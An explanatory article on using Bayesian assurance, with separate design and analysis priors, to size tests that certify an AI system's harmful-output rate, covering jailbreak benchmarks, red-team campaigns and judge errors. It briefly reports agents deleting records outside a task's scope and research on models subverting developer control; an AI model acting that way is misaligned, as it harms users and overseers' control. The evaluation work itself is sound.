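# Bayesian assurance for sizing AI safety evaluations: design priors and analysis priors on failure rates

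## Failure rates, certification and the two priors

Bayesian assurance is the probability, estimated before a test begins, that the test will succeed. It is Bayesian because the calculation treats uncertainty as a probability distribution and revises it as results come in. Statisticians developed the idea for clinical trials, where a drug company has to decide how many patients to recruit before it knows how well the drug works.

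The developer of an AI system can face much the same decision. Suppose it wants an outside body to accept that its chatbot gives dangerous instructions in at most one conversation in a hundred. To test this, it has to pay red-teamers (people who try to provoke the forbidden behaviour) to hold conversations with the chatbot, and pay graders to count the bad ones. It has to choose the number of conversations before it knows whether the result will satisfy the outside body. If it chooses too few, the outside body may remain unconvinced even if the chatbot gives no dangerous instructions during the test.

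The failure rate, θ, is the probability that one trial, drawn according to the protocol, ends in the harmful or forbidden behaviour. A trial is whatever unit the parties agree to count, such as a prompt, a response or a red-team campaign. The certifier is the party that decides whether the evidence is enough, and the threshold, θ0, is the highest failure rate it will accept. A test plan (n, c) means running n trials and passing the system if at most c of them fail. No one can observe θ directly, so the certifier has to infer it from the number of failures.

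### Who certifies AI systems in 2026

The independent evaluators that exist at the end of 2026 fall short of being certifiers. In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic used that right when METR examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could still share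 their highest-level conclusions about risk.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) portrays the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. An Illinois law of July 2026, SB 315, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier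 AI" (July 2026).

Investigating a system and publishing the findings differs from passing or failing it against a number. Apollo Research, for instance, will study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, and whether models do so when developers use them internally. Both questions are about whether something happens, rather than how often. To size an AI evaluation by assurance, a method from medicine and hardware testing, the parties must agree on a threshold before calculating anything.

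### Counting failures

Suppose every trial has the same probability θ of failing, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the others. Then the number of failures Y in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

P(Y = y) = C(n, y) × θ^y × (1 − θ)^(n − y)

Here C(n, y) is the number of ways to place y failures among n trials. Independence is a strong assumption for AI systems, because fifty variants of one jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) tend to all work or all fail.

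The binomial formula gives the probability of the data when θ is known. A certifier has to infer θ from the data, which requires a prior belief about θ. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1). Its mean is a/(a + b), and a + b is roughly the number of trials that would carry as much information as the prior. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(100, 900) both have a mean of 10%, but a handful of results will shift Beta(1, 9) far more than Beta(100, 900).

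The beta distribution is convenient because updating it takes only addition. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior (the belief before the data) by the probability of the data. Both are proportional to a power of θ times a power of 1 − θ, so multiplying them adds the exponents. A Beta(a, b) prior therefore becomes a Beta(a + failures, b + successes) posterior (the belief after the data), where a success is a trial without the forbidden behaviour.

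Suppose a certifier starts from Beta(1, 1), the flat distribution on which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally credible. The certifier will pass the system if, after the test, there is at least a 95% posterior probability that the failure rate is 1% or less. The developer runs 300 trials and none of them fails. The posterior is then Beta(1, 301), which gives a probability of 1 − 0.99^301, or 95.1%, that the failure rate is at most 1%, so the system narrowly passes. If one trial had failed, the posterior would have been Beta(2, 300) and the probability 80.4%. With 300 trials, this certifier therefore allows no failures, and the test plan is (300, 0).

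### Power and assurance

The traditional measure of the developer's chance of passing that test is power, the probability of passing at a single assumed failure rate θ. For the plan (300, 0), power is (1 − θ)^300, which is 74% if the true failure rate is 0.1% and 22% if it is 0.5%. A system with a failure rate of 0.5% would therefore fail the test nearly four times in five, even though that rate is half the maximum the certifier allows.

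A developer that reports "74% power" has assumed that its failure rate is 0.1%, which is the very thing in doubt. Suppose it honestly thinks 0.1% and 0.5% equally likely. Then its chance of passing is the average of 74% and 22%, or 48%. That average is the assurance of the plan. Real beliefs spread over a continuum of values, so the average becomes an integral:

Assurance = ∫ P(Y ≤ c | θ) × p(θ) dθ

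The weighting function p(θ) is the design prior, the distribution over the failure rate that predicts the results of the test.

Switching from power to assurance can change a sample size considerably. The statistician Tony O'Hagan gave an example in a chapter of Briggs's *Statistical Methods for Cost-Effectiveness Research* (2003). An earlier calculation for a trial of a new treatment gave 762 patients per arm, enough for 70% power if the treatment's net benefit (health gain converted into money, less extra cost) was exactly £2,800. When O'Hagan replaced the exact figure with a prior distribution and required 70% assurance instead, the sample size rose to 1,048 per arm.

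As O'Hagan pointed out, the two 70% figures are different requirements, so needing more patients for the second doesn't mean the first calculation was wrong. The increase comes from allowing for the possibility that the treatment isn't cost-effective. O'Hagan's prior gave it a 77.4% chance of being cost-effective. Assurance can't exceed that figure, because even a trial large enough to settle the question would have only a 77.4% chance of finding the treatment cost-effective. Ren and Oakley (2014) describe this limit in *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* by saying that a trial cannot "beat the prior". Power has no such limit, and enough patients can bring it as close to 100% as desired.

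### Why two priors

The certifier in the example used Beta(1, 1) as its analysis prior, the distribution it combines with the test results to decide pass or fail. The developer can plan with a different distribution, and O'Hagan argues that it should. Someone presenting results to persuade others should leave their own opinions out of the analysis, since the audience may think them prejudiced. A flat or sceptical prior is more suitable there, or perhaps one based on a consensus of informed people. But a company deciding how much to spend needs its best guess about what will happen, so a prior that represents no knowledge is, in O'Hagan's words, "simply not an option". Ren and Oakley add that the sponsor loses most if the trial fails, so nobody should object to it using everything it knows to judge that risk.

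The running example from here on uses a failure-rate threshold of 1%, a required posterior probability of 95%, an analysis prior of Beta(1, 1) and a design prior of Beta(1, 999). The design prior has a mean of 0.1% and carries as much information as a thousand trials. A developer whose internal testing has gone well might hold such a prior. The probability that the system meets the threshold is 99.996% under the design prior and 1% under the analysis prior.

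Using the same prior for planning and certification gives useless results. If the certifier adopts the developer's Beta(1, 999), its probability that the system is good enough is above 95% before anyone has run a trial, so the system passes on the developer's prior alone. If the developer plans with the certifier's Beta(1, 1), the assurance of the plan (300, 0) is 1/301, about 0.3%, and no number of trials can raise it above 1%. A developer that believed this would not bother with a test.

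Pan and Banerjee (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Approach for Sample Size Determination*, found a similar breakdown for normally distributed data. When the same prior is used for design and analysis, assurance tends to one half at any sample size if the prior is very vague, and to 0 or 1 regardless of the data if it is very confident. Using separate priors removes the problem. Ordinary power is then the limiting case in which the design prior shrinks to a single point and the analysis prior becomes completely uninformative.

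*Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) cites 2013 work by Muirhead and colleagues that argued for using the same prior for design and analysis. That seems right for a person who runs a test to settle their own mind, since one person should have one set of beliefs. It seems much less right when one organisation pays for the test and another judges it, because they have different information and different things to lose. One aim of Anthropic's evaluator programme is to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. As long as some of that gap remains, two priors describe the situation more accurately than one.

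### From drug trials to reliability tests

Averaging power over a prior is older than the word "assurance". *A Review of Bayesian Perspectives on Sample Size Derivation for Confirmatory Trials* (Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that Crook and Good used this average in 1982, in work on contingency tables, and called it "strength". In medicine the usual starting point is a 1986 paper by Spiegelhalter and Freedman. Ren and Oakley credit that paper with both the averaged probability and the name "average power", but Kunzmann and colleagues think it only implied the quantity, and find the name in later work by Spiegelhalter and others.

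The name "assurance" goes back at least to O'Hagan and Stevens (2001), in *Bayesian Assessment of Sample Size for Clinical Trials of Cost-Effectiveness*. Wilson and Farrow trace the use of different priors for design and analysis to the same paper. Each prior represents the beliefs of a different group of people. O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005), in *Assurance in clinical trial design*, extended the term beyond cost-effectiveness, defined it as the unconditional probability that a trial will yield a positive outcome, and showed how to compute it for yes-or-no and other kinds of data. The terminology never became standard, and Kunzmann and colleagues count about a dozen names for the same quantity, including "probability of success" and "predictive power".

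One substantive disagreement in that literature is whether a mistaken favourable result counts as a success. Spiegelhalter and Freedman proposed counting a trial as a success only if it favours the new treatment and the treatment really is better. O'Hagan's assurance counts every favourable result. In AI certification, a mistaken favourable result is a false certification, where a system passes although its failure rate is above the threshold. Kunzmann and colleagues remark that a company with a short horizon might be happy with any pass, whereas a regulator would want to count only the correct ones. The choice makes almost no difference to the developer in the running example, because under its own design prior the probability of a false pass with the plan (300, 0) is less than two in a million, but that figure offers little reassurance to a certifier that does not share the prior.

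Wilson and Farrow brought assurance out of medicine in 2019, by their account for the first time. Their subject was the reliability demonstration test, in which a manufacturer puts n items on test and passes if at most c of them fail. Engineers had long sized such tests by two risks: the producer's risk that a good product fails and the consumer's risk that a bad one passes. In the classical version someone has to name an "acceptable" and a "rejectable" level of reliability, a step that Wilson and Farrow call somewhat artificial, and a later Bayesian version used a single prior for planning and for judging. Wilson and Farrow gave the design prior to the producer, who takes the risk of a failed test, and suggested that the analysis prior should come from the consumer or a sceptic. (They model the probability that an item survives, so their beta parameters stand in the opposite order from those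 used here.)

The mathematics carries over unchanged, with the developer as producer and the certifier as consumer. Wilson and Farrow's main example of a yes-or-no test is an emergency diesel generator at a nuclear plant, which either works on demand or does not. With a language model, however, the parties may first have to negotiate what counts as a demand and what counts as a failure.

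## Stating the claim and the pass rule

Before anyone picks a prior, the parties have to write down which behaviour they are counting, what one trial consists of, what threshold applies and how sure the certifier needs to be. Until they define the behaviour and the trial, θ isn't a specific rate, so a belief about it has no meaning.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a failure rate depends not only on the model but also on the scoring rule, the threat model, the sampling protocol and the procedure for provoking harm. For example, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put harmful requests to eight open-weight models, and 11% of the responses broke the benchmark's rules. When they rewrote the same requests using known jailbreaks, the figure rose to 19%.

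### What counts as a failure

Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates for jailbreaks, partly because researchers disagree about what a success is. Some count any response without an explicit refusal, some count a real attempt to answer, and others count only a response that serves the harmful purpose.

The benchmark's rule is a good template for a written definition. Each response gets a score from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and another for how far it helps someone carry it out. In most hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. General background scores only 1 for help, so a model can describe a crime factually without failing. Nine reviewers applied the rule to the same 40 responses. Their inter-rater reliability (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.88 for the final verdict, but 0.54 and 0.63 for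 the two scales.

The prompts must also be ones that a safe system should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, inspected 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found requests such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they thought only one would clearly lead a compliant model to break OpenAI's policy.

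Most large evaluations use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes shift the threshold. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the formula. If the judge catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of acceptable responses, a system exactly at the threshold will show a flagged rate of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ0

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good responses. A system at the 1% threshold will then appear to fail 1.89% of the time. Because of false alarms, even a system that never fails would have only a 5% chance of getting through 298 trials without a flag. People can recheck every flagged response, but that won't recover the failures the judge missed. Feng and colleagues estimate both error rates from a small human-labelled sample, then tighten the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. The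 calculations below assume a perfect judge.

### What counts as a trial

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported harmful behaviour on four of them, or 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, and readers cannot calculate it from the card.

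The choice of unit matters even more when an attacker can keep trying. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, someone who asks 392 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed per-response and per-attack rates. One jailbreaking method scored 89% with 392 attempts at each prompt, while its rival scored 31% with one. A threshold of 1% per 392-attempt attack is therefore much stricter than 1% per response, because it would require a per-response rate of about 1 in 39,000.

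For agents, which take actions such as editing a database, the choice is often between tasks and runs. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business tasks, starting each run with a fresh database so that runs could not affect one another. Some runs did irreversible damage, such as deleting records outside the scope of the task, but no combination of model and task did damage in every run. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. In the development runs, a single run of a damage-prone combination showed no damage 80% of the time. Running each task once can help estimate the average rate across tasks, but it can't show that any particular task is safe.

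An adaptive red-team campaign, in which the attacker reads each answer before deciding what to try next, is one trial however many probes it contains. The fiftieth probe builds on what the first forty-nine revealed, so the probes aren't the independent trials that the binomial formula assumes. A second trial has to start over with a different operator or random seed, and with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur thinks counting probes as trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse her method in their own favour.

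Counting each probe as a trial, when the trial should be a whole campaign, can change the result. In the running example, a certifier who counted 300 unsuccessful probes as 300 trials would certify the system. If those probes make up a single campaign, they count as one trial and raise the certifier's probability that at most 1% of campaigns succeed only from 1% to 2%.

Campaigns can still be informative. Kaur imagines one that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A benchmark that has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. A campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones is far less useful, and five repetitions that found nothing would cut the odds less than eightfold. To tell which kind of campaign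 they have, evaluators need to try it on a model known to have the dangerous capability and estimate how often it succeeds against acceptable models. Kaur writes that laboratories often build models with the capability, but almost none report the result of this test.

The parties may have to accept a looser threshold for campaigns, which cost much more than prompts. With a flat prior, thirteen campaigns without a success are enough for a 95% probability that at most 20% of campaigns succeed.

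### From a threshold to a test plan

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as a claim that its rate is below a stated threshold. They find that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the thresholds their policy claims imply.

Even an explicit threshold can be ambiguous, because it may limit either the observed violation rate or the true one. Under the MLCommons grading scheme in *AILuminate* (2025), a system earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its responses are violations, which is a limit on the observed rate. On a test of 12,000 prompts, a system could earn the grade with up to twelve violations, and one with a true rate of 0.125% would do so about 27% of the time. If a certifier with a flat prior wanted a 95% probability that the true rate was at most 0.1%, they could permit only six violations.

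The simplest case to calculate is a test with no failures. If the failure rate is exactly θ0, one trial is clean with probability 1 − θ0, and n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − θ0)^n. A higher failure rate makes a clean run less likely still. So a certifier who wants any system above the threshold to have at most a 5% chance of a clean run needs

(1 − θ0)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ0). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small θ0, ln(1 − θ0) is about −θ0, n has to be at least about 3/θ0. This is the rule of three. Equivalently, zero failures in n trials gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff use the rule, under regulatory requirements, when a particular side effect has not appeared in a trial.

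For a threshold of 1%, the exact answer is 299 trials. The certifier in the running example needs only 298, because its flat prior has the same effect as one extra clean trial. After n clean trials, its posterior probability that θ is above θ0 is (1 − θ0)^(n + 1). More generally, after y failures in n trials, that probability equals the chance of seeing y or fewer failures in n + 1 trials when the rate is exactly θ0. The number of failures allowed, c, is the largest y for which this chance is 5% or less. That gives the following plans:

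| Failures allowed (c) | Fewest trials (n) | Highest observed rate that passes | Chance of passing if θ is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298 | 0% | 74% |
| 1 | 472 | 0.21% | 92% |
| 2 | 627 | 0.32% | 97% |
| 3 | 772 | 0.39% | 99% |

Adding trials without reaching the next row only lowers the developer's chance of passing. With 400 trials the certifier still allows no failures, so a system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 67% chance of passing, down from 74% with 298 trials.

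The later rows pass a system that has been seen to fail, which is less lenient than it may look. A system with a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing only one suggests a lower rate. By Kaur's calculation, one failure favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly seven to one.

### Deriving the strictness from costs

The 95% requirement is only a convention, and a certifier can derive its own figure from the costs of error. Let L be the loss ratio, the cost of passing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Passing the system has an expected cost of L × P(unsafe), measured in needless delays, and holding it back has an expected cost of P(safe). Passing is the better choice when the first is no greater than the second, which means

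P(θ > θ0 | data) ≤ 1/(1 + L)

Two papers on approving manufacturing processes, *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) and *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), derive the same kind of rule. A 95% requirement implies that a wrong pass is 19 times as bad as a needless delay. That loss ratio seems low if the failure is help with a serious crime. With a ratio of 100, the certifier would require 99.01%, and the zero-failure plan would grow from 298 trials to 459. With a ratio of 1,000, it would need 687. A stricter requirement adds relatively few trials because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of the loss ratio, whereas a failure-rate threshold ten times lower takes about ten times as many.

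Kaur puts the rule in terms of how far the evidence has to move the certifier. Let O0 be the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. The results multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results from an unsafe system divided by their probability from a safe one. The odds after the test must be no more than 1/L, so the likelihood ratio must be no more than

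τ = 1/(L × O0)

With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, τ is 0.01, so the results must be at least 100 times more likely from a safe system than from an unsafe one. The certifier in the running example starts from odds of 99 to 1 against the system being safe, because its flat prior assigns only 1% probability to failure rates of 1% or less. With a loss ratio of 19, the evidence must shift the odds by a factor of 1,881, which takes 298 clean trials. A different analysis prior would change that factor.

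### What a clean benchmark can certify

Kaur applied this kind of arithmetic to eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 items. She took only the sizes from the suites and assumed the failure rates. Two of the suites don't measure harmful output, since XSTest tests for needless refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. We can therefore learn about sample sizes from the audit, but very little about the quality of the suites.

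One of the eight is AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts. Zero failures on it bounds the failure rate at 0.57% with 95% confidence, which meets a threshold of 1%. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. In the running example that model should pass, but for a certifier whose threshold is below 0.1%, each such pass would be a false certification. Keeping the chance of such a pass below 5% takes about 2,995 prompts, and even with the largest suite the chance is 12%. For a model with a true failure rate of 1%, keeping the chance below 5% takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

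For rarer failures, the numbers soon exceed any realistic budget. Kaur compares an unsafe model that fails at rate p with a safe one that fails at rate r × p, and usually sets r to 0.5 because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is then [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np(1 − r)). Setting this equal to τ, and n to the largest affordable number of trials N, gives the lowest failure rate at which a clean benchmark can supply the required evidence:

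p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

With 100,000 trials and a τ of 0.5, which requires only that the odds halve, the limit is about 1 in 72,000. With a τ of 0.01, it is about 1 in 11,000. Kaur argues that for failure rates below the limit, the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that the rate of helping with chemical or biological weapons, for instance, is below the limit, because nobody has good estimates of such rates.

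The limit assumes a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that also counted borderline answers would raise p and might bring it above the limit, but the test would then certify a different behaviour. The limit also assumes roughly independent trials, and related prompts make the problem worse. It also assumes passive testing, in which evaluators fix the prompts in advance and count every result equally. Kaur accepts that a cleverer way of provoking rare failures could move the limit.

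Some methods now exist for estimating the rates of rare failures. Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for the alteration. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing a model's parameters. In its most verifiable tests, on events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, although the tests used small models and a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable estimates of harmful-output rates from a tenth of the usual number of samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses patterns in failures to measure error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%.

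In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only prompts and responses. Their method moves towards the behaviour in steps, estimates the probability of each step given the last, and multiplies these probabilities. As few as 200 evaluations were enough. Their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in those two models they measured excessive length under an artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading the results as deployment rates.

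Kaur's limit therefore applies to counting clean trials, and rare failures may be measurable in other ways. These methods don't yet give a certifier a replacement for the (n, c) plan, because weighted failures don't follow the binomial distribution. Their estimates may also be far too low if the search misses one of the ways a model can fail.

### Certifying one model and comparing two

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than an old one, which usually takes more trials than bounding one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%, though a run with no failures on the same prompts would certify a single model against a 1% threshold.

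Comparing 3,679 prompts with the 299 of a zero-failure test exaggerates the difference, because a model with a failure rate of 0.5% would usually fail the zero-failure test. For a fairer comparison, suppose the certifier in the running example runs 2,000 trials and allows up to 12 failures, which gives that model a 79% chance of passing. Those 2,000 trials are still far fewer than the 7,358 needed to compare two models.

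Comparing two systems also requires more of the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers break 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to make different kinds of mistakes on each system. A certifier assessing one system only needs the judge's error rates on that system.

The MLCommons grades below "Excellent" are also relative to a reference system. "Very Good", for example, requires at most half the reference system's violation rate, so a developer can earn it without showing that its own system's rate is below any fixed threshold.

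## Setting the certifier's analysis prior

The figure of 298 clean trials in the running example depends on the certifier's uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), as well as the 1% threshold and the 95% requirement. With a different prior, the same pass rule could require over a thousand clean trials or none.

### The uniform prior

A uniform prior gives the certifier little initial confidence in the system, though it looks neutral because it treats all failure rates alike. It assigns each range of rates a probability equal to its width, so the certifier in the running example starts out only 1% confident, and with a threshold of 0.1% it would start at 0.1%. The prior also puts half of its probability on systems that fail more often than not, which few people would expect of a chatbot that a company wants certified. HiBayES, a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, uses uniform priors, according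 to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

Although the uniform prior is pessimistic about the system, it requires one trial fewer than the classical calculation, which uses no prior. This is because high failure rates are easy to rule out. A system with a 10% failure rate would pass 100 trials without a failure about once in 38,000 attempts, and one with a 5% rate about once in 170. A run of early trials without failures therefore removes most of the certifier's initial pessimism. The remaining trials separate rates below 1% from rates slightly above it, and the uniform prior gives the range from 1% to 5% only four times as much probability as the range below 1%. The number of trials depends much more on the shape of the prior in this region than on how pessimistic the prior is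 overall.

Other priors that could be called neutral have a different shape there. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a standard alternative that concentrates probability near 0 and near 100%. A certifier using it would need only 191 clean trials to pass the system. Beta(0.01, 0.01) concentrates probability even more at these extremes, and a certifier using it would pass the system after a single clean trial.

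Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, studied this disagreement for events that are possible but have not yet happened. In one example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical imaging and none has a serious reaction. The uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. Beta(a, a) priors with a below 1 give smaller upper bounds, which approach zero as a does. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such priors are not really noninformative when no event has occurred. A certifier therefore can't defend its choice of prior just by calling it uninformative.

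### Sceptical priors

Wilson and Farrow suggest a sceptical prior that gives only a small probability, such as 5%, to the product meeting its target. If the target is a failure rate below 1%, a uniform prior gives it a probability of only 1%, so a certifier using the sceptical prior may be more lenient than one using the uniform prior.

The 5% figure also leaves most of the prior undecided. Both of the last two priors in this table satisfy it:

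| Analysis prior | Mean failure rate | Probability that θ is at most 1% | Probability that θ is at most 0.1% | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1% | 0.1% | 298 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.4% | 2.0% | 191 |
| Beta(1, 5.10) | 16.4% | 5% | 0.51% | 293 |
| Beta(2, 34.9) | 5.4% | 5% | 0.06% | 437 |

For a Beta(1, b) prior, the posterior probability that θ is above θ0 after n clean trials is

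(1 − θ0)^(b + n)

Before the test, n is 0, and this probability is 95% if b is 5.10. It falls to 5% when b + n reaches 298.07, so the certifier needs 293 trials. For a Beta(2, b) prior the corresponding probability is

(1 − θ0)^(b + n) × [1 + (b + n) × θ0]

Here the probability starts at 95% when b is 34.86 and falls to 5% when b + n reaches 471.5, which takes 437 trials.

Between 0 and 1%, the density of Beta(1, 5.10) is almost level, while the density of Beta(2, 34.9) starts at zero and rises almost in proportion to θ, so most of the 5% probability it gives to rates below 1% lies close to 1%. Clean trials raise the probability of the lowest failure rates most, but Beta(2, 34.9) gives those rates very little probability initially. Its lower mean is misleading, because a developer who compared only the means would prefer it, even though it requires 144 more trials.

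Each observed failure adds 1 to the first parameter, so starting at 2 instead of 1 is equivalent to starting with one failure already counted. The certifier with a Beta(2, 34.9) prior therefore needs the same total as the one-failure plan under the uniform prior, 472 trials. The certifier's prior supplies about 35 of these.

Wilson and Farrow's sceptical prior also has a 2 in this position. Their target for the diesel generator was a failure rate of at most 4%. Giving the manufacturer 50% assurance took 227 trials with a classical significance test and 279 with the sceptical prior.

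A certifier should have a reason for using a sceptical prior. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) suggests one where several closely related drugs have already failed, though it notes that this has not been standard practice. An AI certifier could similarly justify a sceptical prior by citing failed tests of the developer's earlier models.

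### Mixtures of views

Members of a certification board may disagree about the prior. Suppose one member holds the uniform prior and another holds Beta(1, 99), which gives the system a 63% chance of meeting the threshold. Deciding alone, the first member would need 298 clean trials and the second 200. The board could average the two priors with equal weights to form a mixture prior.

The mixture needs 202 trials, almost the same as the optimist's prior alone, because Bayes' rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability that the member's prior gave to the results. The optimist's prior gave 200 clean trials a probability of 33% and the uniform prior gave them 0.5%, so such a run reduces the uniform prior's share of the mixture from 50% to 1.5%. Even if the board starts with 90% of the weight on the uniform prior, it needs only 217 trials. To convince every member, the board has to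 apply the pass rule to each prior separately, which takes 298 trials.

The FDA considers this shift in weight an advantage when one part of the mixture comes from earlier trials, because the analysis then relies on the old data only to the extent that the new data agree with them. The shift is less attractive when the parts are the opinions of people who are all supposed to be satisfied.

Mixtures can also describe a developer's uncertainty about which prior the certifier will use. For this case, Wilson and Farrow work out the number of failures allowed under each possible prior, then average the developer's chances of passing. The certifier still has a single prior, so no one's posterior is a mixture in this calculation.

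### Lumps of probability

A beta distribution assigns no probability to any single failure rate, but a certifier may want to give one particular rate, most obviously zero, a positive probability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) allows for this because some safety-critical software may be free of faults.

Putting a lump of prior probability at a failure rate of zero greatly favors the developer. If the certifier puts 10% of its probability at exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly, it needs 75 clean trials instead of the 298 it would need without the lump. With 1% at zero it needs 191, and with 50% only 16. A system with a failure rate of zero would pass every trial, so each clean trial makes zero more probable relative to every other rate. A single failure rules out zero, and the certifier that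 put 10% there would then need 472 trials in total, more than six times the original plan.

A language model generates text partly at random and could in principle produce almost any text, so a failure rate of exactly zero is hard to defend. Moving the lump of prior probability from zero to one failure in a million barely changes the calculation, so the certifier would still need good evidence that failures are that rare.

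A certifier might instead suspect a hidden weakness. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) analyzed JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and found a 90% probability that at least one request would get a harmful answer more than 98% of the time. If such requests make up 2% of the trials the protocol draws, the system's failure rate is about 2% even if it never fails on the others.

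With 10% of the probability at a failure rate of 2% and the rest uniform, the certifier needs 365 clean trials. With half the probability there, it needs 461. A lump at 5% adds no trials at all, even if it holds half the probability, because 298 clean trials would be almost impossible at that rate. The suspicion that costs the developer most is of a weakness just bad enough to break the threshold. (If the protocol never draws the requests that expose a weakness, more trials won't help.)

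### Priors that pass an untested system

Some analysis priors let a system pass without any trials. The certifier can detect them by checking whether the prior probability that θ is at most θ0 already reaches the 95% needed to pass.

A prior can fail this check without looking extreme. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues judged that the average risk was 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and that the risk had a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. These modest judgements gave a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior. It carries only as much information as 28 patients, but a certifier using it with a 1% threshold would require no data. A small prior sample size, one of the measures the FDA suggests for judging a prior's influence, is therefore not enough to show that a prior is harmless.

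Earlier test results can have the same effect. The FDA describes a drug that has succeeded in adults and is being considered for children. If the prior for the children's trial included the adult results at full weight, the prior alone would typically meet the success criterion before any child took part. In the running example, a certifier that added 1,000 failure-free internal trials to its uniform prior would pass the system before running any tests of its own, just as if it had adopted the developer's design prior.

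One remedy is a power prior, which counts each earlier result as a fraction of a new one. If that fraction is a tenth, the 1,000 internal trials count as 100. The certifier's prior is then Beta(1, 101), and the developer has to run 198 new trials. The right fraction depends on how relevant the old trials are, and the FDA expects sponsors to justify it in advance.

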